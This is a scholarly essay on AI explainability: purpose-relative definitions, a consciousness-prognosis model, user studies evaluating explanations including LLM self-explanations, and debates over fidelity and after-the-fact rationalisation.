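Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a medical model that has few of these problems. In *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks* (2018), Song, Yang and colleagues tried to predict which patients with long-lasting disorders of consciousness after a brain injury would recover. Doctors and families use such predictions when deciding on treatment, sometimes including whether to continue life support.

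The model has nine inputs. Five come from a brain scan that measures activity while the patient is at rest. The other four are the patient's age, how long the disorder has lasted, and two inputs that together record whether the cause was a blow to the head, a stroke or a lack of oxygen. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉.

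The score predicts how many signs of consciousness the patient will show at least a year later, on a scale from 0 to 23. If it is 13.9 or more, the model predicts recovery, meaning at least the ability to follow commands.

Song and colleagues fitted the weights to data from 63 patients at a hospital in Beijing. They then tested the model on 25 other patients from the same hospital, scanned on a different machine, and on 24 patients in Guangzhou. It was about 88% accurate in both tests. The rates they report imply the following numbers of patients.

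| | Beijing | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 25 | 24 |
| Recovered, as predicted | 10 | 6 |
| Did not recover, as predicted | 12 | 15 |
| Did not recover, though the model predicted it | 1 | 3 |
| Recovered, though the model did not predict it | 2 | 0 |

The model was equally accurate in Beijing and Guangzhou, but a third of the Guangzhou patients it predicted would recover did not. Predicting that nobody would recover would have been right for 18 of the 24 patients (75%) in Guangzhou, but for only 52% of those in Beijing. When Song and colleagues used only the clinical inputs, without the scans, accuracy was 68% in Beijing and 83% in Guangzhou. Adding the scans therefore led to five more correct predictions in Beijing but only one more in Guangzhou.

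Song and colleagues describe their model as interpretable. They can rank its inputs by importance, and the highest-ranked is the connection between a part of the default mode network, which contributes to inward thought, and a part of the executive control network, which supports active exploration of the outside world. In healthy people, activity in one tends to fall when activity in the other rises. The model gives the connection a negative weight, so patients whose brains still show this opposition get higher scores. An earlier study found the opposition between such networks in healthy people and in patients who recovered, but not in patients with impaired consciousness.

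In Nyrup and Robinson's terms, the model has low complexity and a good semantic mapping, and its developers had some of the relevant domain knowledge. But these features alone do not determine whether it is explainable, because different purposes require different inferences.

Researchers who study consciousness need to infer what the model's correlations imply for theories of the brain and whether they agree with other findings. The developers did this when they compared the connection between the two networks with earlier results. Nyrup and Robinson therefore consider the model highly explainable for research. They add that researchers who insist on connecting every part of a model with what they already believe would miss new discoveries. The odd correlation with the car park is hard to connect with existing beliefs, and it might be worth investigating for that reason.

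### Using the model at a new hospital

Suppose a physician has to decide whether to use the model at her hospital, which has a different kind of patient. She could wait until someone has tested it there, but this would take time and money and delay any benefits. Nyrup and Robinson ask what she can conclude from an explanation of the current model alone. She needs to infer from the results in Beijing and Guangzhou how well the model will work at her hospital. Philosophers of science call an inference from one population to another extrapolation.

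She cannot learn this from the weights, because they don't show what produces the correlations. Activity in the default mode network also varies with childhood poverty, meditation experience, depression, antidepressant use and inflammation, among other things. If more of her patients took antidepressants, for example, nobody knows whether the model would give some of them the wrong scores. It might even remain as accurate overall but become much less accurate for one group of patients. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is not fully explainable for this purpose, because neuroscientists lack the necessary domain knowledge.

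The physician can still draw some useful inferences without it. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 patients at her hospital recover, and that the model makes errors at the same rates as in Guangzhou. It would correctly predict all 10 recoveries, but it would also wrongly predict recovery for 15 of the other 90 patients, so only 40% of its predictions of recovery would be correct. She can work this out from the published results, but she can't tell from them whether the error rates would be the same at her hospital. Song and colleagues want a much larger study because only 31 of their 112 patients recovered, and they say the model will need calibration before people use it with scans from other sites.

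The missing knowledge is in neuroscience. Everybody can read the model's weights, and more information about the formula wouldn't help. This isn't a problem for the definition as long as we are clear about what needs explaining. The physician needs an explanation of the model's reliability, and nobody can fully give one yet. Saying only that "the model" is not explainable could mislead people into asking engineers for a simpler formula when they need neuroscientists to study antidepressants.

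### Combining the model with other evidence

Physicians who already use the model have to combine its predictions with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is more common in patients who recover. One patient has a predicted score of 18 but tests negative, while another has a score of 13 and tests positive. The hospital can give a new treatment to only one of them. By the developers' cut-off, the model predicts recovery only for the first patient, but it is unclear how much the blood test results should count against that prediction.

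Part of the answer depends on whether the two kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the blood test is positive for all six patients at Guangzhou who recovered and for six of the 18 who didn't. The model wrongly predicted that three of those 18 would recover. If the enzyme is unrelated to the brain activity that the model uses, we would expect about one of the three to test positive. Seven patients would then have both a prediction of recovery and a positive test, and six of them (86%) would recover. But if the same brain activity produces the enzyme, all three might test positive. Nine patients would then have both, and six of them (67%) would recover, the same share as with the model's prediction alone.

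Researchers could collect data on how the two kinds of evidence go together, but this becomes impractical when there are many kinds. Ten tests with two possible results each have 1,024 combinations, about nine times the number of patients in the study. Knowing what produces the enzyme would let a physician infer which results are likely to go together without testing every combination. As in the case of the new hospital, she lacks domain knowledge, in this case of how the enzyme is related to brain activity.

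Even all this knowledge might not be enough. Nyrup and Robinson cite clinicians who think medical judgement depends partly on tacit knowledge, which comes only through practice. The nurses who monitored the sepsis tool needed experience of working with it as well as formal knowledge of how it worked. Nyrup and Robinson therefore conclude that the consciousness model is not fully explainable for clinical reasoning either. They expect physicians to discover what else they need to know as they use the model.

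This second reason fits their definition less well. If a physician has all the information but still needs practice, her inferential ability is incomplete even though the explainer may have no more to tell her. It seems odd to call this a limit on how explainable the model is *with explanations*, since no explanation would remove it. We could instead say that explaining the model is only one part of preparing her to use it.

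### What an audience wants and what it should be able to do

Other accounts of explainability start with the people who need explanations. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is. They distinguish people by their roles, such as creating a system, examining it, operating it or being subject to its decisions. People's goals depend on their roles and determine what kind of explanation they need.

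Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches such roles with questions about what a system does, why, how and where. The questions come from David Marr's theory of how to study information-processing systems. For example, an operator needs to know *what* the system does, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs. People subject to its decisions need to know *why* its outputs are appropriate, meaning what connections in the world make them a good guide. In the consciousness case, a physician would need to know which scans produce which scores, and a patient's family would need to know why scans are related to recovery.

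Roles are a helpful starting point but may be too coarse. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based accounts for failing to separate what people know from what they need. A model's creators may need details about individual cases to correct its errors, but an auditor with much less technical knowledge might want the same details. One person can also have several roles or move between them. The consciousness case supports this criticism. A physician deciding whether to adopt the model needs different inferences from one weighing it against a blood test, even though both may be the same person.

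Nyrup and Robinson also differ from these accounts in starting from the purposes of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, rather than from the audience's own interests. Those purposes can include things the audience *should* be able to do but has no wish to do. Suppose customers who were refused a bank loan only want to know how to get one next time. A regulator may think they should also be able to tell whether the bank treated them unfairly. A survey of what the customers want would miss this, but the definition shows that the bank and the regulator may disagree about what an explanation is for, not how well it works.

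The drawback is that a company describing its own system can choose an easy purpose. If it only wants patients to be able to follow the instructions on the screen, it can truthfully call the system explainable to them, even if they can't tell when to challenge a result. Nyrup and Robinson want people to state their purposes openly so that others can dispute them, but this will help patients only if somebody raises their concerns. Asking the people affected can complement this approach, because it is a good way to find purposes a company has overlooked, even if their wishes shouldn't always decide the matter.

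An explainer can also learn what the audience needs while explaining. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) treats an explanation as something that a person and a system construct together, with a goal that depends on both the explainer and the situation. Nyrup and Robinson's definition allows for this, because a patient's question can make a new purpose salient. A system that was explainable enough at the start of the conversation may therefore not be by the end.

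### Astrology as a good explanation

If the standard for an explanation depends on its purpose, it may seem that anything could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson discuss an example adapted from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's criticism of Bas van Fraassen, who also held that explanation depends on context. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and his relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Suppose the only salient purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, whether or not it is true. Information about the stars might serve this purpose well, and by the definition it would then be a good explanation.

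Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but they think it matters less than one might expect. An explanation that is good in this conversation may be bad in almost every other. People also rarely want only a coherent story. The relatives presumably want one that is at least partly accurate, which astrology can't give them, because the stars don't affect comas and the model doesn't use information about the stars.

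Nyrup and Robinson also doubt that adding a truth requirement to the definition would help us argue with astrologers, who would say that astrology is true. If someone claims only that astrology makes for a coherent story, we can object on ethical grounds. Patients and their families have a right to truthful information, and giving them only a comforting story is paternalistic and may be manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this criticism is stronger than saying that astrology never explains anything. They also want to leave room for the view that helping a dying patient find meaning in the end of his life can sometimes matter more than accuracy.

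The ethical criticism is good, but I think they concede more than they need to. Their own account of a good explanation requires the audience to be able to draw the relevant inferences *competently*. A relative who infers from Saturn's position that the patient will get worse next week is following the rules of astrology, but she is not competent to predict what happens to people in comas. If following the rules were enough, Kelp's storyteller, who made up a history of the Indian elephant, would understand elephants whenever people only wanted a good story. It is more natural to say she understands her story. Similarly, the astrologer has helped the relatives draw inferences about a story, but not about the patient or the prediction.

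Potochnik's requirement gives the same result, since neither the patient's condition nor the model's prediction depends on the stars. Ordinary judgements are more mixed. Wilkenfeld notes that we may call a theory an explanation, though a bad one, even when we know it is false, as long as it would account for the phenomenon if it were true. But if someone presents such a theory, we are inclined to say that she hasn't explained anything.

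We can require an explanation to support correct inferences instead of requiring everything in it to be true, which would exclude too much. A simplified description of a neural network may get many details wrong but still let people correctly predict what the network will do in the cases they care about. An astrologer may still insist that her inferences are correct, but we can compare her predictions with what happens to patients. If we decide that a dying man needs a comforting story more than an accurate one, we can say that comfort matters more than explanation in his case, without having to say that the story explains his illness.

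### Information that does not explain the system

Nyrup and Robinson do not claim that all the information an audience needs explains the system itself. Facts about antidepressants would help the physician decide whether to use the consciousness model, but they explain something about brains, not how the model calculates its scores. Their definition also does not specify which question the information answers, whereas Zednik assigns particular questions to particular people.

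Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, tie their definition more closely to the system. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a system, which people interpret with their background knowledge and which lead them to understand the system. They agree with Nyrup and Robinson that the result depends on what the audience already knows. But they would presumably treat the facts about antidepressants as background knowledge that helps the physician interpret an insight into the model, not as an insight itself.

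Nyrup and Robinson also distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use a thing, from structural understanding of how and why it works. Somebody who knows only that a switch turns on a light can use the switch. If she also knows that it closes an electrical circuit, she can apply that knowledge to many other devices. In their view, the kind of understanding she needs depends on the purpose, so an explanation of the circuit is not automatically better.

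Developers and users can sometimes remedy a lack of explainability without more information. For example, a developer can replace a model with a simpler one, or a hospital can train its staff to reason better about the model it has. Nyrup and Robinson point out that we can ensure people are able to explain whatever needs explaining either by making more things explainable or by reducing the number of things that need an explanation.

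However, if the information need not explain the system, a mere assurance might be enough. Suppose a trustworthy engineer tests the consciousness model at the new hospital and tells the physician that it is right about nine patients in ten. The physician can now infer that using it would be reasonable. By the definition, the model has become more explainable to her for this purpose, although she has learned nothing about why it works.

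Nyrup and Robinson could reply that the assurance supports very few inferences. It doesn't help the physician recognise patients for whom the model is likely to be wrong, or tell whether a new scanner will make the model less reliable. In most hospitals these inferences would also be relevant, and she would need to know more about what the model's success depends on. But if she only has to decide whether to use the model this month, the engineer's assurance may be enough. In that case, it would be clearer to say she has good evidence that the model is reliable than to say anyone has explained it to her.

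## Testing whether an explanation of a model has worked

People who explain a model can check in three ways whether their audience understands it. They can ask people how well they understand the model or how confident they feel. They can set a simulation test, in which people predict the model's output for new or altered inputs. Or they can see how well people do the task the explanation was meant to help with, such as deciding when to overrule the model.

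If understanding is the ability to draw the relevant inferences, performance on the task is the best of these measures. Asking people whether they feel they understand doesn't test their inferences. A simulation test covers only inferences about the model's output, and people often need others. For example, Nyrup and Robinson's traffic engineer could predict her system's output without being able to say when its predictions would become unreliable.

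Tests on real tasks are slow and expensive, and in medicine they can be dangerous. Many researchers don't test their explanations on people at all. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which state how an input would have to differ for the model to give a different output. Only 36 of the papers included a user study.

### Ratings and predictions

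In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared 32 undergraduates' ratings of explanations with their scores in two kinds of simulation test. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with two models. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

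- In a forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. She went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.
- In a counterfactual test, she saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of that input. She did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

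People can score well on a badly designed simulation test without understanding the model. Some explanations include the model's output, so people asked to predict that output can copy it. Hase and Bansal therefore gave no explanations for the inputs they tested people on. If the model classifies film reviews, people can also rely on their knowledge of films instead of the model. When the model is right about 90 of 100 reviews, someone who judges every review correctly will predict its output correctly 90 times, even if she has no idea how it works. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs that the model got right against those it got wrong so that this strategy would not help.

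They tested five kinds of explanation. LIME, a widely used method, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which features mattered most for that input. Anchor gives if-then rules under which the model will very probably give the same output. The prototype method shows the known example the model treats as most similar to the input. The decision boundary method shows, step by step, which changes would reverse the output. A composite explanation combined all four.

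The table gives the students' accuracy without explanations and the change, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The last two columns show the same tests as the first two, grouped by kind of test instead of by model.

| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
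| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes, LIME's for the income model and the prototype method's in counterfactual tests, were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even those are uncertain. The true gain from LIME could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and we would expect about one significant result in 20 by chance if none of the explanations had helped.

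The students also rated how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour. Their ratings did not seem to predict whether an explanation would help them in a counterfactual test. They rated the composite explanations among the best, but these explanations did not clearly improve their predictions for either model. With so few students, a weak link between ratings and scores would be hard to detect. Still, the results do not support the common practice of measuring understanding by asking users whether they like an explanation.

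Other experiments that Páez cites were not much more encouraging. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps of the important parts of an image did very little to help people predict how a model would classify new images. In 2021, Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped them identify the factor but not predict the advice, and counterfactual examples helped with neither.

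### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People can also get better at predicting a model without getting better at using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first, about 1,000 people saw one of four versions of the model, and another 252 had no model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All four versions made the same predictions, so any differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

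After ten practice apartments, each participant saw 12 more. For each one, she guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave her own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the version with eight features and no formula. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistakes.

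This is surprising, because the formula contains information that could help people notice the mistake. Suppose it adds $300,000 for every bathroom. The model will then price a three-bathroom apartment $600,000 higher than a one-bathroom apartment with the same floor area. Anyone who doubts that buyers would pay so much for two extra bathrooms can infer that the model's price is too high.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared for participants who saw an extra note pointing out the unusual apartments. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula then corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments also supports this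 suspicion. People who saw the formula with all eight features did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following them and at estimating prices.

For judging the explanation, it hardly matters whether we say that these people didn't understand the model or that they understood it and overlooked something. A short note was enough to correct them, which suggests an oversight, but the man with the computer textbook also failed because something did not occur to him, and perhaps a hint would have helped him too. Either way, if people need a note to use the formula, then the formula is a good explanation only when somebody supplies the note. In real life, that person would first have to know which apartments the model gets wrong.

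### The illusion of depth

People might rate an explanation highly when it doesn't help them because they overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is. Ylikoski discusses this tendency, which Keil calls the illusion of depth of understanding. Participants in Keil's experiments had this illusion, and they lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after trying to explain how devices work.

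The feeling of understanding is useful but unreliable. Nobody has time to understand everything thoroughly, so people use the feeling to judge when they probably know enough to stop looking and start acting. But it is hard to know in advance what a complete explanation would look like, so people can easily stop too soon.

Ylikoski suggests several causes of the illusion among scientists, and these causes could also affect people who use explanations of AI. Scientists often work hard to learn a theory or a mathematical tool, and may then mistake understanding it for understanding the thing they study. Similarly, someone who has learned to read LIME's charts may think she understands the model. Scientists may also collect facts about the causes of an event without asking which question these facts answer. For example, a list of every feature a bank's model used may not explain why it refused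 an applicant and accepted her neighbour. Psychologists have also found that people think an event is more probable once they have a story that explains it. A plausible account of why a model gave an answer might therefore make people more confident that the answer is right, even if the account is not evidence for it.

Ylikoski recommends making explanations more explicit. One way is to state exactly which contrast needs explaining, such as why the bank refused this applicant rather than that one. Another is to write the explanation out as an argument, which exposes hidden assumptions but not circular reasoning. He is less hopeful about training the feeling of understanding, because research on reading suggests that people find it hard to learn to judge how well they have understood a text.

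### Language models that explain themselves

The older experiments mostly used charts, rules and formulas. Language models can explain their own answers in fluent prose, but these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations still help people predict what a model will say. They used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so their results may not hold for current models.

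Yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some reasoning to answer. Each of 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave their reasons. Then they saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and repeated these steps.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
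|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. How much they helped depended on how Hong and Roth had altered the question. When the alteration added background facts, the explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption, for example by asking about a president instead of a king, they raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. For altered questions written by an older model, GPT-3.5, accuracy fell slightly.

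The volunteers' reasons show how the same kind of explanation can help or mislead. One person used a remark about free school lunches for eligible pupils to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed lunch. This worked because the explanation contained a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question. Another person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer can distract people.

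This is suggestive evidence of an illusion of depth among users of AI explanations, although Hong and Roth do not describe it that way. The volunteers always answered first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice. They also rated their confidence in single predictions, not their understanding of GPT-4. A closer copy of Keil's experiments would ask people to rate how well they understand a model, explain how it would deal with an unfamiliar kind of question, and then rate their understanding again.

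Experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, so researchers increasingly give simulation tests to other AI models instead. Hong and Roth did both. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison is rough, because the AI judges answered a wider range of questions and could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often. But on the questions that people also answered, an AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

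*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate AI stand-in on each type of explanation and another without any explanations, then compares how well they predict the original model. It justifies this partly by saying that simulation scores are known to correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. Hase and Bansal's results cast some doubt on that correlation. Even a strong correlation would link the scores only to people's opinions, which may not reflect what those people can do.

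An AI stand-in may also do well without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. A stand-in that already knows how language models tend to answer a question hardly needs an explanation, much like the person who predicts a model's verdicts on films from what she knows about films. Researchers can check for this by testing the stand-in without the explanation, or with one for a different question.

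*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether better prose makes explanations more informative. The researchers took the piece of evidence that had most influenced a model's answer and had a language model rewrite it more fluently. This improved an AI judge's predictions only very slightly. People might react differently, since good prose could make them more confident without telling them anything new, as some of GPT-4's explanations seem to have done.

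Since 2020, explanations have become more fluent, and AI models often take the tests in place of people. The tests have changed less and still mostly measure whether someone can predict a model's next output, not whether they know when to rely on the model.

### Choosing a test

Researchers have proposed choosing a test based on which ability the audience needs. One such scheme distinguishes six abilities, which the table applies to the apartment model.

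| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Say what the number on the screen stands for |
| Assessing | Pick out apartments that the model prices badly |
| Predicting | Estimate the model's price for a new apartment |
| Intervening | Find a change that would raise the model's price by $100,000 |
| Explaining | Say why the model prices one apartment above another |
| Designing | Build a model that does the same job |

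The abilities later in the list tend to be harder to acquire, but people don't always acquire them in this order. An engineer who knows nothing about property may be able to explain how the model calculates a price but not tell whether the price is sensible. Not every explanation should aim at the hardest ability. A seller may only need to know what she could change about her apartment, whereas a buyer needs to recognise a bad price. Participants who saw the simple formula did better at predicting but worse at assessing, so if we had only tested simulation, we would have recommended the formula to the buyer.

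*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* instead distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Both can be shallow or deep. One example is a program that prints the song "99 Bottles", counting down by one each verse while the count is above zero.

- Shallow comprehension means knowing that the program repeats certain lines until the count reaches zero.
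- Deep comprehension includes noticing that it will print "1 bottles" near the end.
- Shallow enabledness means being able to make the song start at 77.
- Deep enabledness means being able to rearrange the program so that it prints "1 bottle".

A test of one form of understanding may miss another. Given a program that prints the lyrics of "99 Bottles of Beer", a student might replace 99 with 77 because she has seen someone else do it, but not know why the program stops at zero. Another student might notice the mistake in the last verse but not know how to correct it. According to *Forms of Understanding*, comprehension and enabledness (knowing how to do something) depend on each other, and complex actions usually require some comprehension.

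For an inferentialist, the difference between shallow and deep forms of knowledge matters more than the difference between knowing that and knowing how. A student can learn the shallow forms by memorising what the teacher said. To notice "1 bottles", or to correct it, she has to work out what happens in a case the teacher may never have mentioned. A good test of an explanation should therefore include cases the explanation does not cover, whether the test asks people to state something or to do something.

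### The charge of rationalisation

So far we have assumed that the explanations are accurate. But many methods, including LIME, explain a complicated model after the fact by building a simpler model that imitates it. Babic and colleagues objected in 2021 that such methods produce rationalisations, which are not necessarily the real reasons for the original model's output. They argued that people who accept these rationalisations get only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

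Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives a more cautious version of the objection.

1. The model that provides the explanation does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It does not match the original's outputs perfectly.
3. If an explanation has both of these faults, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, after-the-fact explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

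Fleisher accepts the first two premises. As the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out, if the simple model always matched the complicated one, nobody would need the complicated one. He rejects the third premise because scientific models have the same faults. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that treats the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This is plainly false, but it lets them see how sharing can be beneficial in the long run without considering everything else that affects evolution.

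According to Fleisher, such falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations, can help people understand something in three ways. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can show which factors make no important difference, for example by setting them to zero. And they can draw attention to one causal pattern by leaving out others, even important ones. He argues that LIME's falsehoods do all of this. LIME represents a neural network as a short weighted sum, and gives no weight to features that hardly affect the output. It also considers only small changes to an input, which are often the most useful to know about. For example, it is easier for a loan applicant to increase her income a little than to change how many loans she has already taken out.

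This is a good reply to the view that an inaccurate explanation can never provide understanding. But flagging works only if people recognise the falsehood. Biologists know that no population of bats is infinite, so they won't draw conclusions about real populations from that assumption. A loan applicant who sees that her address had a weight of zero can't tell whether the model really ignored it or whether LIME left it out to keep the explanation short. The same explanation could therefore mislead her while containing only a harmless idealisation for the engineer who built the model.

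Fleisher admits that current methods often lack the support that good scientific models have. LIME and another popular method, SHAP, may identify different features as most important for the same output, and some methods can be deliberately fooled. He defends after-the-fact explanation in principle, but not every current explanation.

He also answers the worry that we can't check these explanations because we don't fully understand the original model. He says we are in much the same position with bats and the climate, which we can study only through models. This concedes too much in one respect, because if we have access to an AI model, we can change an input and run it again, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats with one condition changed. So we can test whether an explanation gives the right answers to what-if questions about the model's output, even without knowing how the model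 works.

### From a simpler model to success in using the system

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also defends false but useful representations. He thinks an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and that we cannot give true explanations of what opaque models such as deep neural networks do. He therefore argues that researchers should aim for understanding, which he thinks does not always require truth. He recommends interpretative models, such as small decision trees that approximate a larger model. He compares such representations to a subway map, which distorts distances and tunnel routes but must show the right lines, stations and connections.

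According to Páez, a good interpretative model has to fit the original model closely enough, show clearly where it stops being reliable, and be easy enough for its intended users to understand. These aims can conflict, since a decision tree with thousands of branches may fit the original well but be impossible to follow. He also notes that there is little research on how long people need to understand an interpretative model, which matters to a busy doctor.

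Páez contrasts this with purely functional understanding, which concerns only a model's purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs. He thinks functional understanding is not enough for trust, because patterns in past data may not continue when circumstances change. He also thinks it is not enough for deciding who is to blame when a model causes harm, which requires knowing why the model produced the harmful output. He allows that people may need only accurate outputs when little is at stake, for example when a website recommends films.

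In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adds a criterion of success that, like Ylikoski's, judges people's understanding of a system by what they can do with it, which may include profiting from it or even gaming it. A simpler model needs to resemble the original only in the functions that matter to its users. This criterion fits the inferentialist view well and has the advantage of being testable.

Unlike Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, Páez doesn't require even what-if inferences to be true. He argues that we often can't verify them because they concern situations that never happen. This worry is reasonable for the climate but, as with Fleisher's bats, less so for an AI model that we can run on altered inputs. We can therefore require the answers to be correct, even if the decision tree that people use to find them looks nothing like the inside of the original model. If we gave up this requirement as well,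 it would be hard to say what makes a use of the system successful.

### When low fidelity defeats an explanation

An explanation can pass a simulation test while misdescribing the model. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, and its model rejects everyone who lives in the north of a city and approves everyone else. The model does not use income.

| | Earn less than $30,000 | Earn $30,000 or more | Model's decision |
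|---|---|---|---|
| North | 380 | 20 | Refused |
| South | 30 | 570 | Accepted |

Somebody looks through these decisions and explains them by saying that the model refuses people who earn less than $30,000. This rule matches the model's decision for 380 people in the north and 570 in the south, or 95% of the applicants. Anyone who learns it will probably score about 95% on a simulation test with ordinary applicants, and may well feel that they understand the model. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on what they want to do with it.

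| Purpose | What the income rule implies | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate refusals among 1,000 similar applicants | 410 refusals | Refuses 400 |
| Estimate refusals when pay has risen and only 100 applicants earn less than $30,000 | 100 refusals | Still refuses 400, if as many live in the north |
| Advise a refused applicant in the north whose pay will rise to $35,000 | She should apply again | Refuses her again |
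| Check whether the bank treats the two districts differently | No district matters | Refuses everyone in the north |

The rule is quite good for the manager who needs to know how many refusal letters to print. It is useless or worse for the other purposes, which require correct inferences about cases where income and address don't follow their usual pattern. A counterfactual test would reveal the problem if it included people in the north with higher incomes. So would a method like LIME, provided it altered the addresses and reran the model. But a test with randomly chosen applicants would contain few such cases, and an average score would hide the rule's errors on them. Hong and Roth likewise found that the measured benefit of an explanation depends on how researchers alter the questions. Researchers need to choose test cases that suit the explanation's purpose.

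This also shows why no single minimum level of fidelity suits every use. The income rule matches 95% of the model's decisions but is no use to the auditor. A much less accurate explanation may be enough for a developer looking for faults. If LIME suggests that a model recognises animals by the background of the photograph, she can change the background and see whether the output changes. If LIME is wrong, she loses only a little time. Low fidelity does less harm when people treat an explanation as a hint to check than when they have to rely on it.

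Some purposes require the explanation itself to be true, not just its predictions. Fleisher argues that people who are refused a loan, a job or their freedom are owed the reasons for the decision in a form they can understand. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, that should be the actual reason. Suppose she lives in the north and earns $25,000. The income rule correctly predicts that the model will refuse her, but it gives her a false reason, so she may not realise that she has grounds for complaint.

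When an approximation is not good enough, one option is to replace the model. Rudin argues that for many tasks a model simple enough for people to follow is about as accurate as an opaque one, although many developers disagree about tasks such as translation and image recognition. Páez mentions a short list of if-then rules that estimated stroke risk about as well as some much more complicated methods. If a bank made its decisions with a list like that, it could show applicants the rules themselves and would not need to check the fidelity of an approximation. Its staff might still need help to notice when the rules give a bad result, as people did with the apartments.
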